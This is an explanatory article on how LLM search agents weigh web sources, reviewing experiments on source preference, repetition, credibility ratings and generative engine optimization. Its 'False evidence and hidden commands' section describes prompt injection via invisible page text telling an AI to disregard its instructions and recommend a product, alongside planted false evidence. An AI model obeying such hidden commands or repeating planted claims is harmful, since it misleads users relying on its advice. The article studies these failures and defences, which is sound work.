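# How Language Model Agents Judge the Credibility of Web Sources, and How That Judgment Is Manipulated

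## How a search agent comes to believe a web page

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, reads the results, and writes an answer or acts on them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer such a mode, and people ask it questions they once typed into a search engine, such as which product to buy, which treatment works better, or what to do about a landlord who keeps the deposit. The agent chooses which pages to rely on and gives the user a conclusion, whereas a search engine returns a list of links and leaves that choice to the user. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that users then rely on the agent's judgment of pages they have not inspected, on a web where anyone can publish.

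The agent therefore has to decide, several times while writing one answer, how far to believe a site. By default nobody gives it a list of sites to trust, but it behaves as if it ranked them. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, took shopping, hotel and academic search results and changed only the site each item appeared to come from. All 12 models they tested picked the same items more often under some sites' names than under others.

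### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks which vitamin D supplement to buy. The model can answer from memory or search the web. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, including facts about specific products, and answers directly when the knowledge is stable. A shopping question therefore calls for a search. The number of searches varies widely by model. Chen and colleagues ran 13 models on 44 recommendation questions, each in one clean and six manipulated versions, and the average number of searches per case ranged from 1.2 for GPT-5.4-nano to 4.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They interpret the GPT models' low counts as a sign that those models rely on memory.

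Next the agent rewrites the question as search queries. In its guide for website owners, Google calls this step "query fan-out", meaning that the model generates several related queries at once. In the guide's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches on herbicides, chemical-free weeding and prevention. The supplement question might become "best vitamin D3 brand" and "vitamin D dose for adults". The choice of queries already skews the evidence the agent finds, since the first is likely to bring up shops and review sites, and the second to bring up health agencies.

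A search engine matches each query against its index, its stored record of collected pages, and returns a ranked list. Google says its AI features use the same core ranking systems as its ordinary search. Many products then sort the results again. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a reranker, a component that scores the retrieved pages for relevance and credibility before the language model writes.

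The model receives less information about a web page than a person sees in a browser. Chen and colleagues represent each search result as a URL, a title, a snippet (the short summary under a search result) and, when available, the text of the page. Roughly 30% of the ordinary results they stored lacked the page text because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading. Anthropic's tool returns the URL, the title, the content and the date the site was last updated. Neither format includes a field for who owns the site or how often it has been right. The site's owner writes the title and the text, and often the snippet too, since search engines can take it from a description embedded in the page.

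The agent can answer from the snippets or open some of the pages. *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes a research system with separate tools for searching and reading. The reading tool fetches the first segment of a chosen page, summarises what is relevant to the query, then either continues to the next segment or stops, and it returns only its accumulated notes to the agent. The agent may therefore skip a page because of its snippet, and a qualification in the tenth paragraph of a page it does open may never reach the model that writes the answer. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text a model can draw on at one time.

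After reading, the agent may search again. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, finds that research agents differ in many details but are converging on a single loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. When the loop ends, the model writes its answer and attaches citations, which in Anthropic's tool consist of a URL, a title and up to 150 characters of the page. Citations are an incomplete record of what influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier tracing studies, note that an agent may visit a page without citing it, and that some cited pages are reflected in the answer more than others.

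Endorsement is the outcome that matters most to the person buying vitamins. Chen and colleagues use the term for when the agent presents a retrieved claim to the user as its own advice. An agent can open a top-ranked page and even cite it without endorsing its claims.

### Where trust enters

Before the model reads anything, the agent already relies on the search engine's estimate of which pages are good, whether or not the model would rate them the same way. In both the Song and the Chen experiments, a search returned at most ten results, so the agent could not see a page ranked eleventh for that query.

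The model that then reads the ten results already has associations with many of the names in them, such as Amazon or the US National Institutes of Health. Those associations come from training, which has two stages.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, using the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the documents as true or false, but the text contains patterns in how writers treat sources. For example, writers put "according to" before some names and "debunked" near others, and they cite certain organisations to settle arguments. A model that predicts such text well has to capture these differences in some form, along with any prejudices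 the writers had.

Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train the model on example conversations. For agents, the examples include whole search sessions, and *AI for Auto-Research* describes developers synthesizing these in bulk. Developers also collect comparisons, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This training can reinforce particular sources even if no one expresses a view about them, for example if raters happen to like answers that cite government agencies, or if the high-scoring sessions mostly end on a handful of domains.

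Written instructions are the most visible route and probably the least complete. A developer using Anthropic's tool can list allowed or blocked domains, which overrides the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" but leaves the model to decide which websites those are. More specific guidance is in the system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation, and outsiders see only part of it. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) examines a leaked copy with 6,471 tokens of search instructions, which asked for two to twenty tool calls on research questions and for several sources to compare. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompt is the one for some chats with web search turned off.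 When Willison asked Claude about the gap in September 2026, it described search and citation guidelines as separate blocks outside the published text. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one fits what the company discloses.

### Reliability, credibility and popularity

Source reliability is how often a source is right, which researchers usually approximate with scores from professional raters. Source credibility is how far a reader believes the source. When the reader is a model, belief here means how much the source's presence changes the model's answer. Source popularity is how many visits, links and mentions a source gets. A popular source can be unreliable, as when a supplement shop's widely read blog is mostly wrong, and a public laboratory's accurate test results can go unread. Counts of how often AI products cite a site measure popularity. Liu and colleagues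 note that repeated citation shows a platform's habits but does not establish that the source deserves trust.

Source preference is a model's tendency to favour one source over another when their content is the same. It is narrower than credibility because it covers only the effect of the source's name on what the model believes.

Researchers measure which sources a model prefers in two ways, and the results may not match. Khan and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, use both. Their direct evaluation asks the model which source it prefers. Their indirect evaluation presents items with the same meaning under different sources' names, controls for order, and records which one the model picks. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) pairs 20 direct questions, such as "Which source seems more dependable?", with tests in which sources contradict each other on a fact. A model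 asked directly can answer with the kind of sentence people write about reputations. During a shopping task, the source's name competes with list position, wording and fit to the question, and nothing in the prompt draws attention to reputation. Where the two measures differ, the model's choices matter more because they are what reaches the user.

### How much a source should move a reader

Judging whether an agent believes a site too much or too little requires a standard. Probability theory supplies one in Bayes' rule, which is simplest in its odds form:

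posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the reader gave the claim before seeing the page, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this claim on this page if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it there if the claim is false.

A reader might start with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that brand X's capsules contain the dose on the label. A testing laboratory publishes a pass for 90% of the brands that meet their label and for 5% of those that don't. A pass for brand X therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82%. A shop that sells brand X would post the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 75% of the time if it were false. That likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the shop's page should move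 the reader only from 20% to 23%, even though it might carry the same sentence as the laboratory's.

The difference comes entirely from how often each publisher would make the claim if it were false. Popularity, polish and an official tone should count only to the extent that they predict that rate. The same rule applies to agreement between sources. A second laboratory that ran its own tests, with the same error rates, would multiply the odds by 18 again, to 81 to 1. A second page that merely copied the first would appear whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds. Someone who sets up several sites to repeat one claim is hoping that the reader will treat the copies as independent evidence.

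No agent is known to do this sum explicitly, and nobody has the true error rates for most websites. A deeper difficulty is that a cue's ratio can change. Once agents treat an institutional name or a scholarly format as strong evidence, people promoting false claims have a reason to copy it. The cue then appears on more false claims, and its ratio falls towards 1.

### Search engine optimization and GEO

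People who publish web pages have responded to incentives like these for decades. Search engine optimization (SEO) is work to raise a site's rank in search results. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists its usual methods as keywords, links from other sites and site structure. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is writing or placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested ways of rewriting a page, the best of which raised its visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. The term now also covers commercial services. Liu and colleagues describe firms that produce content for a client, publish it across many platforms and monitor whether AI products pick it up.

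People disagree about how much GEO differs from SEO. Google tells site owners that ordinary SEO still applies and that many GEO "hacks" do not work on its search. Google has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its results, and its guide offers no measurements. Still, *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points to independent findings that a page's position after retrieval and reranking affects its visibility in the answer far more than its wording does. Neither practice is dishonest in itself. GEO includes a clinic restructuring an accurate page so that an agent can find the dosage table, as well as a seller posting invented trial results on five forums.

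### False evidence and hidden commands

The seller could also tell any AI that reads the page to disregard its instructions and recommend brand X, perhaps in text invisible to human visitors. This is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines as a third party misleading the model by slipping malicious instructions into the conversation. It can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the web page's text as one stream of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications cannot reliably keep the two separate.

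Invented trial results give the agent false evidence but no commands, leaving it to draw its own conclusion. The agent's judgment of sources matters for this kind of manipulation, so some experiments exclude injection. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), for instance, plants relevant, credible-looking material that is false and contains no instructions.

The distinction matters in practice because a defence against commands can fail to stop false evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions found in search results as information. A model can follow that rule and still repeat the findings of a fabricated trial, because the rule covers only instructions. Chen and colleagues compared the two by hiding either commands or third-person claims in the same invisible parts of a page. Gemini-3-Flash recommended the attacker's product on one of 44 questions when the page hid commands,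 and on eight when it hid claims. Most of the other models resisted both.

In practice, the line between prompt injection and false evidence is blurring. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real injections now resemble social engineering, with a plausible story around the request, and that detecting them becomes as hard for a filter as detecting a lie. False evidence never had a suspicious string to filter. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that the agent has to look for further evidence on the claim and then decide which side is more trustworthy, which again depends on how it judges sources.

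## Which sources models prefer when the content is the same

Citation counts can be a misleading measure of which sites an agent favours. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action against firms that copy its pages, so the gap probably has more to do with which companies comply than with how their models rate the BBC. To isolate a preference, an experimenter has to keep the content the same and change only the source named.

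### Real names on matching content

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan and colleagues) tested source preferences in twelve models from six providers, including GPT-4.1-Mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The models chose between pairs of news articles, research papers or products. ChatGPT wrote both news articles on the same topic, and it created both research papers by paraphrasing one paper's title and abstract twice. The two product listings were identical. The researchers then attached real source names, including 20 news outlets for each political leaning, 50 journals and conferences, and 70 online shops. They asked each model which item was better, for example which article had higher journalistic standards. A source's preference percentage is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose it.

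Larger models generally had stronger preferences, measured by the spread (standard deviation) of the sources' win percentages. The spread is zero if every source wins half its contests, and about 29 points if the model follows a strict ranking in which the higher source always wins. On political news, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a spread of 21 points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version had about 8. The smallest Llama model had a spread of exactly zero on shops, but a model that always picked the first item would get the same result, so this doesn't show that it judged products on their merits.

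To see whether the models shared a ranking, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of sources and counts how often two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is +1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two models rank four outlets the same way except that two adjacent outlets are swapped, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Models with strong preferences had closely matching rankings, possibly because their developers trained them on much the same web text. A publisher that does well with one large model can therefore expect to do well with others.

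The rankings also changed with the subject. When the task was to choose papers for a seminar, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its contests on health papers and 19% on computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% on electronics and 51% on groceries. This is sensible, because a medical journal's reputation is weak evidence of a vision paper's quality. Other results were harder to defend, such as the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* outranking a specialist conference on machine translation for papers on computational linguistics.

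On the web, an agent often sees a domain or a social media handle instead of a publisher's name. Many models ranked sources similarly whichever form they saw, as long as the handle or address resembled the name. When it didn't, a model's preference for the source could disappear. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X account. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could also benefit from a publisher's reputation by using a similar name.

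The researchers also replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently favoured sources with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also ranked outlets differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year of founding or the equivalent number of years since.

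### Articles and sellers that really differ

In those experiments, little besides the source's name could influence the model's choice. Khan and colleagues ran a harder test using 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that shows left, centre and right coverage of each event side by side. The model had to choose one of the three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one condition, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles of different leanings in three more.

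Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left and centre outlets. When the swap put a left or centre outlet's name on a right-leaning article, the models still tended to choose the article with that name. Earlier studies had treated such choices as evidence of a model's political views. The swaps suggest that much of the skew comes from trust in particular outlets, although some of it remained when the names were hidden.

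In the sixth condition, the model was told to set aside preconceptions about news sources and judge only the quality of the article. This instruction had little effect, and in some models it increased the share of left and centre choices.

Instructions worked much better in a second case study, in which models chose between sellers offering the same product on Amazon. Most of the sellers were obscure, so the models had to go by price, rating and delivery time. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. When told to prioritise speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. The models also gave more weight to ratings and price than Amazon's algorithm for picking a default seller, which heavily favours goods that Amazon sells or ships. The two case studies are compatible because "choose the cheapest" gives the model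 a visible quantity to follow, while "ignore the outlet" tells it to discard an association without giving it anything specific to use instead.

### Invented sources and a preference score

An experiment that uses real sources can't easily separate a model's preference for newspapers in general from a preference for *The New York Times*, because the model has already learned about that particular paper. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert therefore invented both the facts and the sources. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a date of birth, and a model can't settle the conflict from memory because the entities don't exist. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from the user @GrantedMortal7505. The other sources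 were invented newspapers and private individuals.

The researchers gave the tables to 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to answer A or B. Instead of recording the answer, the researchers read off the probability the model gave to each letter and rescaled the two so that they add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

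They did this once without source labels and once with them. The source preference score is the difference:

SP = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

Suppose that without labels a model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Then P(A) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. The model already leans towards A, perhaps only because A comes first. The researchers then label table A as the civil registry's and table B as the social media user's, and the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27, so P(A) = 0.70. The score is 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, so the labels moved the model ten percentage points towards the registry. They repeat the test with the tables in the opposite order and average over all pairs. If the reversed order gave +0.06, the average for this pair would be +0.08.

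All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Each model's preferences among the four types of source were also consistent. For example, a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals. The combined ranking was government first, then newspapers, then private people and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private people and social media users. The order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer letters to numbers.

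Within each source type, all the models tended to prefer the more popular sources, such as newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, the effect disappeared, so the models were not simply favouring large numbers. The result for followers is clearer than that of Khan and colleagues, who found mixed effects when they showed the follower count in place of the source's name.

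Nationality may matter more than age, gender and academic titles, which had only weak effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models gave very similar ratings when no author was named. Attributing the same statements to Chinese authors lowered all four models' ratings, with the largest drop in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model.

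### Stated and revealed preferences

Both research teams found that a model's answers about which sources it trusts did not reliably predict its choices, although asking would take much less work than running thousands of comparisons.

When GPT-4.1-Mini was asked directly to rank political news outlets, its spread was 29 points, close to a strict ranking. When it chose between articles, the spread fell to 18. Khan and colleagues found that how closely a model's direct rankings matched the rankings implied by its choices varied widely with the model and the type of source. Sometimes the preference reversed. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked about them directly, but accounts with more followers when choosing articles.

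Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers when asked directly which source they believe with their behaviour when resolving conflicts between sources. They tested 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models, or 195 cases. In 139 cases, the direct question showed the same preference as the model's behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, a significant preference reversed. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured young people over old ones when resolving conflicts, but old people when asked whom to believe. Direct questions also made the 13 models' preferences more similar. An audit that relied on direct questions would therefore make models' preferences look stronger and more alike than they are in use.

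### What a forced choice can show

Only the label changes in these experiments, so they can show that it causes the change in the answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the label would matter in ordinary use. Khan and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that gave one outlet a 51% probability and the other 49% would choose the first in every comparison, so a 96% preference rate shows a consistent lean but not necessarily a strong one. The score used by Schuster and colleagues does measure strength, but it is based on probabilities that users never see.

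A forced choice also rules out most of the ways a search agent could handle conflicting claims, such as reporting both or searching again. Schuster and colleagues tested one alternative by adding the option "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing in the tables could settle the question. Nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, with or without source labels, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources.

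A preference between equal items may also be harmless to the buyer. If two shops sell the same lamp at the same price, the buyer loses nothing when the agent picks the more familiar shop, though the other shop loses a sale. The buyer does lose if the agent picks the familiar shop when the other shop's offer is better. These experiments don't show whether the favoured sources are more accurate.

### Repetition beats rank

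Repeating a rival claim was enough to overturn the models' preference for government sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media users in three ways. When two users each supplied a table with the same rival claim, all 13 models favoured the users, and the preference score moved by an average of 34 points. When the rival table appeared once, with both users named in its heading, the models still favoured the government, and the average shift was only 6 points. When a single user's table appeared twice, all the models again favoured the user, with an average shift of 30 points.

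The models responded strongly to an extra copy of the same text but hardly at all to an extra user. Under Bayes' rule, the extra user should matter more, because a second, independent user might add a little evidence and a copy adds none. People show a similar pattern, called the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate. Repeating text may help someone plant false claims more than a good reputation would.

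Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but it reliably restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the teacher's answers even when a table appeared twice. The training minimised this quantity:

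L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term penalises the student when repetition changes its answer. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the tests used only government agencies and social media users, so the student could not do well on the tests by memorising source types.

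The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source was compared with an unlabelled table. The preference for government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the student kept 72.5% of it. When government was compared with social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The repeated tables were exact copies, and the researchers acknowledge that a duplicate filter would also have worked. On the web, repeated claims are usually reworded, and nobody has shown that the trained model would resist that kind of repetition.

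### Tests on newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. Song and colleagues provide the best check on newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Flash. Their agents ran live web searches for 4,822 requests. The researchers compared items that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences, so the problem shows no sign yet of fading as models improve.

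The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model picked the same item under a favoured site's name than under a disfavoured one's.

| Model | Shopping | Hotels | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 27.0 | 20.1 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.5 | 13.3 (not significant) | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 26.5 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 14.9 | 21.4 |

These preferences can lead an agent to pick a worse item for the user. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent picked only one of them. The typical model picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. This fell to 19% when both sites were neutral and 2% when the better item came from the favoured site. The agents saw only titles, snippets and URLs and could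 not open pages. An agent that reads further might rely less on the site's name.

An outlet's name can also outweigh the quality of an article's sourcing. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed screenshots of news articles to seven models that read images, varying the outlet and the sourcing separately. In their main test model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence on the credibility judgment as the sourcing. The model rated a sensational, anonymously sourced version credible under a respected masthead, and a well-sourced version not credible under a tabloid's. The outlet's logo or domain alone could also sway it, but a named author or an authority mentioned in the text had almost no effect. When asked whether an article cited specific sources, the model answered from the text and ignored the outlet, so it could apparently recognise good sourcing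 but gave it less weight than the name.

None of these label-swapping experiments included a Claude model, but a related test did. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that argued for a wrong answer to questions the models could usually answer correctly on their own. On most question sets, the models followed the document more often than not, though GPT and Claude relied on their own knowledge more than the others did. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. The test compares a document with a model's own knowledge, so it can't show which sources models prefer, but it does show that newer models will still follow a page that contradicts what they know.

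The newer experiments also complicate the finding that instructions fail. In Liao and Cao's test, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's effect by 89%. Song and colleagues told five shopping agents that a site's address had no relation to the product's price, but the agents' choices barely changed. The results may differ because Liao and Cao's articles differed plainly in their sourcing, which gave the model another basis for judging them. Song and colleagues' products met the same requirements, and the listing often omitted the price the user had asked about. Agents then made assumptions about the price, explaining that a favoured retailer usually had low prices. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured site's share in all five models, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

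## Whether models give more weight to reliable sources

A model's preference for certain sources helps the user only if those sources are right more often than others. Testing this requires an outside measure of reliability. For news sites, Hause Lin and colleagues created one by combining six sets of ratings by fact-checkers and researchers, which largely agreed with one another, into a single score for each of 11,520 websites.

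### What models say about news sites

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) compared models' ratings with those scores. The updated study covers nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so its numbers are dated. Yang and Menczer gave each model the addresses of 7,523 news sites, without their content, and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site.

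They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For n items without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. Like Kendall's τ, ρ ranges from −1 to +1. If a model swaps the top two of four outlets, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the correlation averaged 0.79 between two models and 0.50 between a model and the experts. Yang and Menczer, too, suspect that the models agree with each other because their training text overlaps. If so, a second model would be a poor check on the first.

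Among models from the same company, the larger ones more often declined to rate obscure sites, and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's site.

Seven of the nine models also had a liberal skew. Compared with the experts, they rated sites with mostly Democratic audiences more generously than sites with mostly Republican ones. Telling a model to identify as a Republican reversed the skew in all nine, and telling it to identify as an Independent brought its ratings closer to the experts'.

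### Whether the source changes the answer

A model's high rating for Reuters matters to the user only if a claim from Reuters changes the model's answer more than the same claim from a fringe site. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a method called Learn2Discern. A model first answers a numeric question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then tell it that a named outlet gave a certain number, ask "What do you think now?", and record the new answer.

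The outlet's number is the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, so most of the claims are false. The 132 outlets are real news sites, with 22 for each combination of two reliability levels (based on Lin's scores) and three popularity levels (based on links to the site). The researchers paired outlets with claims at random, which separates the effect of the outlet from that of the claim.

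Call the model's first answer P₁, its second answer P₂, the outlet's claim C and the true value T. The size of the update is:

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

Source discernment is the correlation between the update and the outlet's reliability:

source discernment = ρ(Δ, reliability)

Truth discernment asks whether the model moves further for claims that would bring it closer to the truth. It uses the improvement the claim offers:

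I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

Suppose the true figure is 40% and the model first answers 50%. Adopting a claim of 40% would cut its error from 10 points to 0, an improvement of +10, while adopting a claim of 80% would raise its error to 40 points, an improvement of −30. A discerning model would change its answer more in response to the first claim, perhaps because 80% is implausible given what else it has learned. Most of the 299 US chatbot users the researchers surveyed agreed that models should have both kinds of discernment.

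Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. When trials shared the same question and claim, the more reliable outlet produced the larger update 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Popularity had about twice the effect of reliability, but both effects were small (overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness.

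Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. When an outlet contradicted a correct answer, GPT-5 kept the answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. Across all the models, when a model started with a wrong answer and changed it, it moved away from the truth about as often as towards it.

Newer and larger models were mostly better at truth discernment but not consistently better at source discernment. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. The larger model had slightly better source discernment (by 0.02 to 0.03) in two of four comparisons with a smaller model, and no advantage in the other two. The researchers' explanation is that better reasoning helps a model spot an implausible number, whereas judging an outlet requires specific knowledge of it.

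The scoring may somewhat understate how much the models distinguish between sources. Updates are measured in each question's own units, so a question about a country's population can produce far larger updates than one about a percentage, which adds noise to the correlation. The comparison within a question avoids this, but it counts a tie as half a win. A model that ignores both outlets, or fully adopts the claim from both, produces a tie and pulls the result towards 50%.

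Another possible explanation is that the model doubts the claim's source because it has only the user's word for what the outlet said. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-5-Mini that they had searched the web and verified the outlet's statement, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither change significantly affected source discernment.

### Knowing a source's reliability and using it

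A model could fail this test because it misjudges outlets or because it doesn't apply its judgment. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 and then to update more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the expert scores. The updates correlated at 0.089 with the expert scores but at 0.46 with the models' own ratings.

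The models did use their own ratings when told to, though far from fully, and errors in those ratings weakened the link between their updates and the outlets' actual reliability. The 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings guided the updates. The models saw the claim before they rated the outlet, so an implausible number in the claim could have lowered both the rating and the update.

The rating prompt still raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating also raised it, but made models change their answers too readily, including correct ones. Asking models to check first whether their original answers were correct helped them keep correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment, but no prompt was best on every measure.

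Models also used outside claims best on the sets of questions where their first answers were already most accurate. This is unfortunate for search agents, because people want them to search when the model doesn't know the answer.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap between judging sources and acting on the judgment. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan fiction site. Each document carried a matching web address. The researchers told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and gave them three tasks, with irrelevant web pages mixed in:

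- Answer a question when only a dubious document contains an answer. The correct response is "I don't know".
- Answer a question when a trustworthy document and a dubious one give different numbers.
- Write a factual summary from a trustworthy document and a dubious one, leaving out facts that only the dubious one contains.

The table shows error rates in percent when the dubious document was a 4chan post and the trustworthy document, if included, came from Britannica.

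| Model | Post alone | Post contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 18.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 10.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.8 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| o3 | 99.2 | 1.3 | 40.7 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica's number over 4chan's, but it repeated 4chan's number almost every time it had no other source. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did best at resolving contradictions. Model size mattered less. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was barely better than the 4-billion-parameter version.

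A model can flag a source as doubtful in its reasoning text and still repeat the source's claims in its answer. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a fan fiction story was creative writing and needed corroboration. It found none, but its draft mentioned grants for local projects, and the final summary named the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which appeared only in the story.

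Some of the errors are milder than repeating the less reliable source, because the model recognises the better source but declines to rely on it. The researchers inserted contradictory details into pairs of real news articles. Gemini's error rate on these pairs was 24%, but that includes the 22% of cases in which it answered "I don't know". When asked to explain, it usually said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

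The same gap appears when the warning sign is in the evidence itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models in three professional fields, using sources that backed their claims with fabricated statistics, such as an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The models reliably detected the fabrication when they examined a source by itself, but treated the statistics as valid when they had to combine several sources that disagreed. In those cases, they sometimes endorsed the fabricated source even after flagging the problem in their reasoning.

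### When the prompt states the reliability

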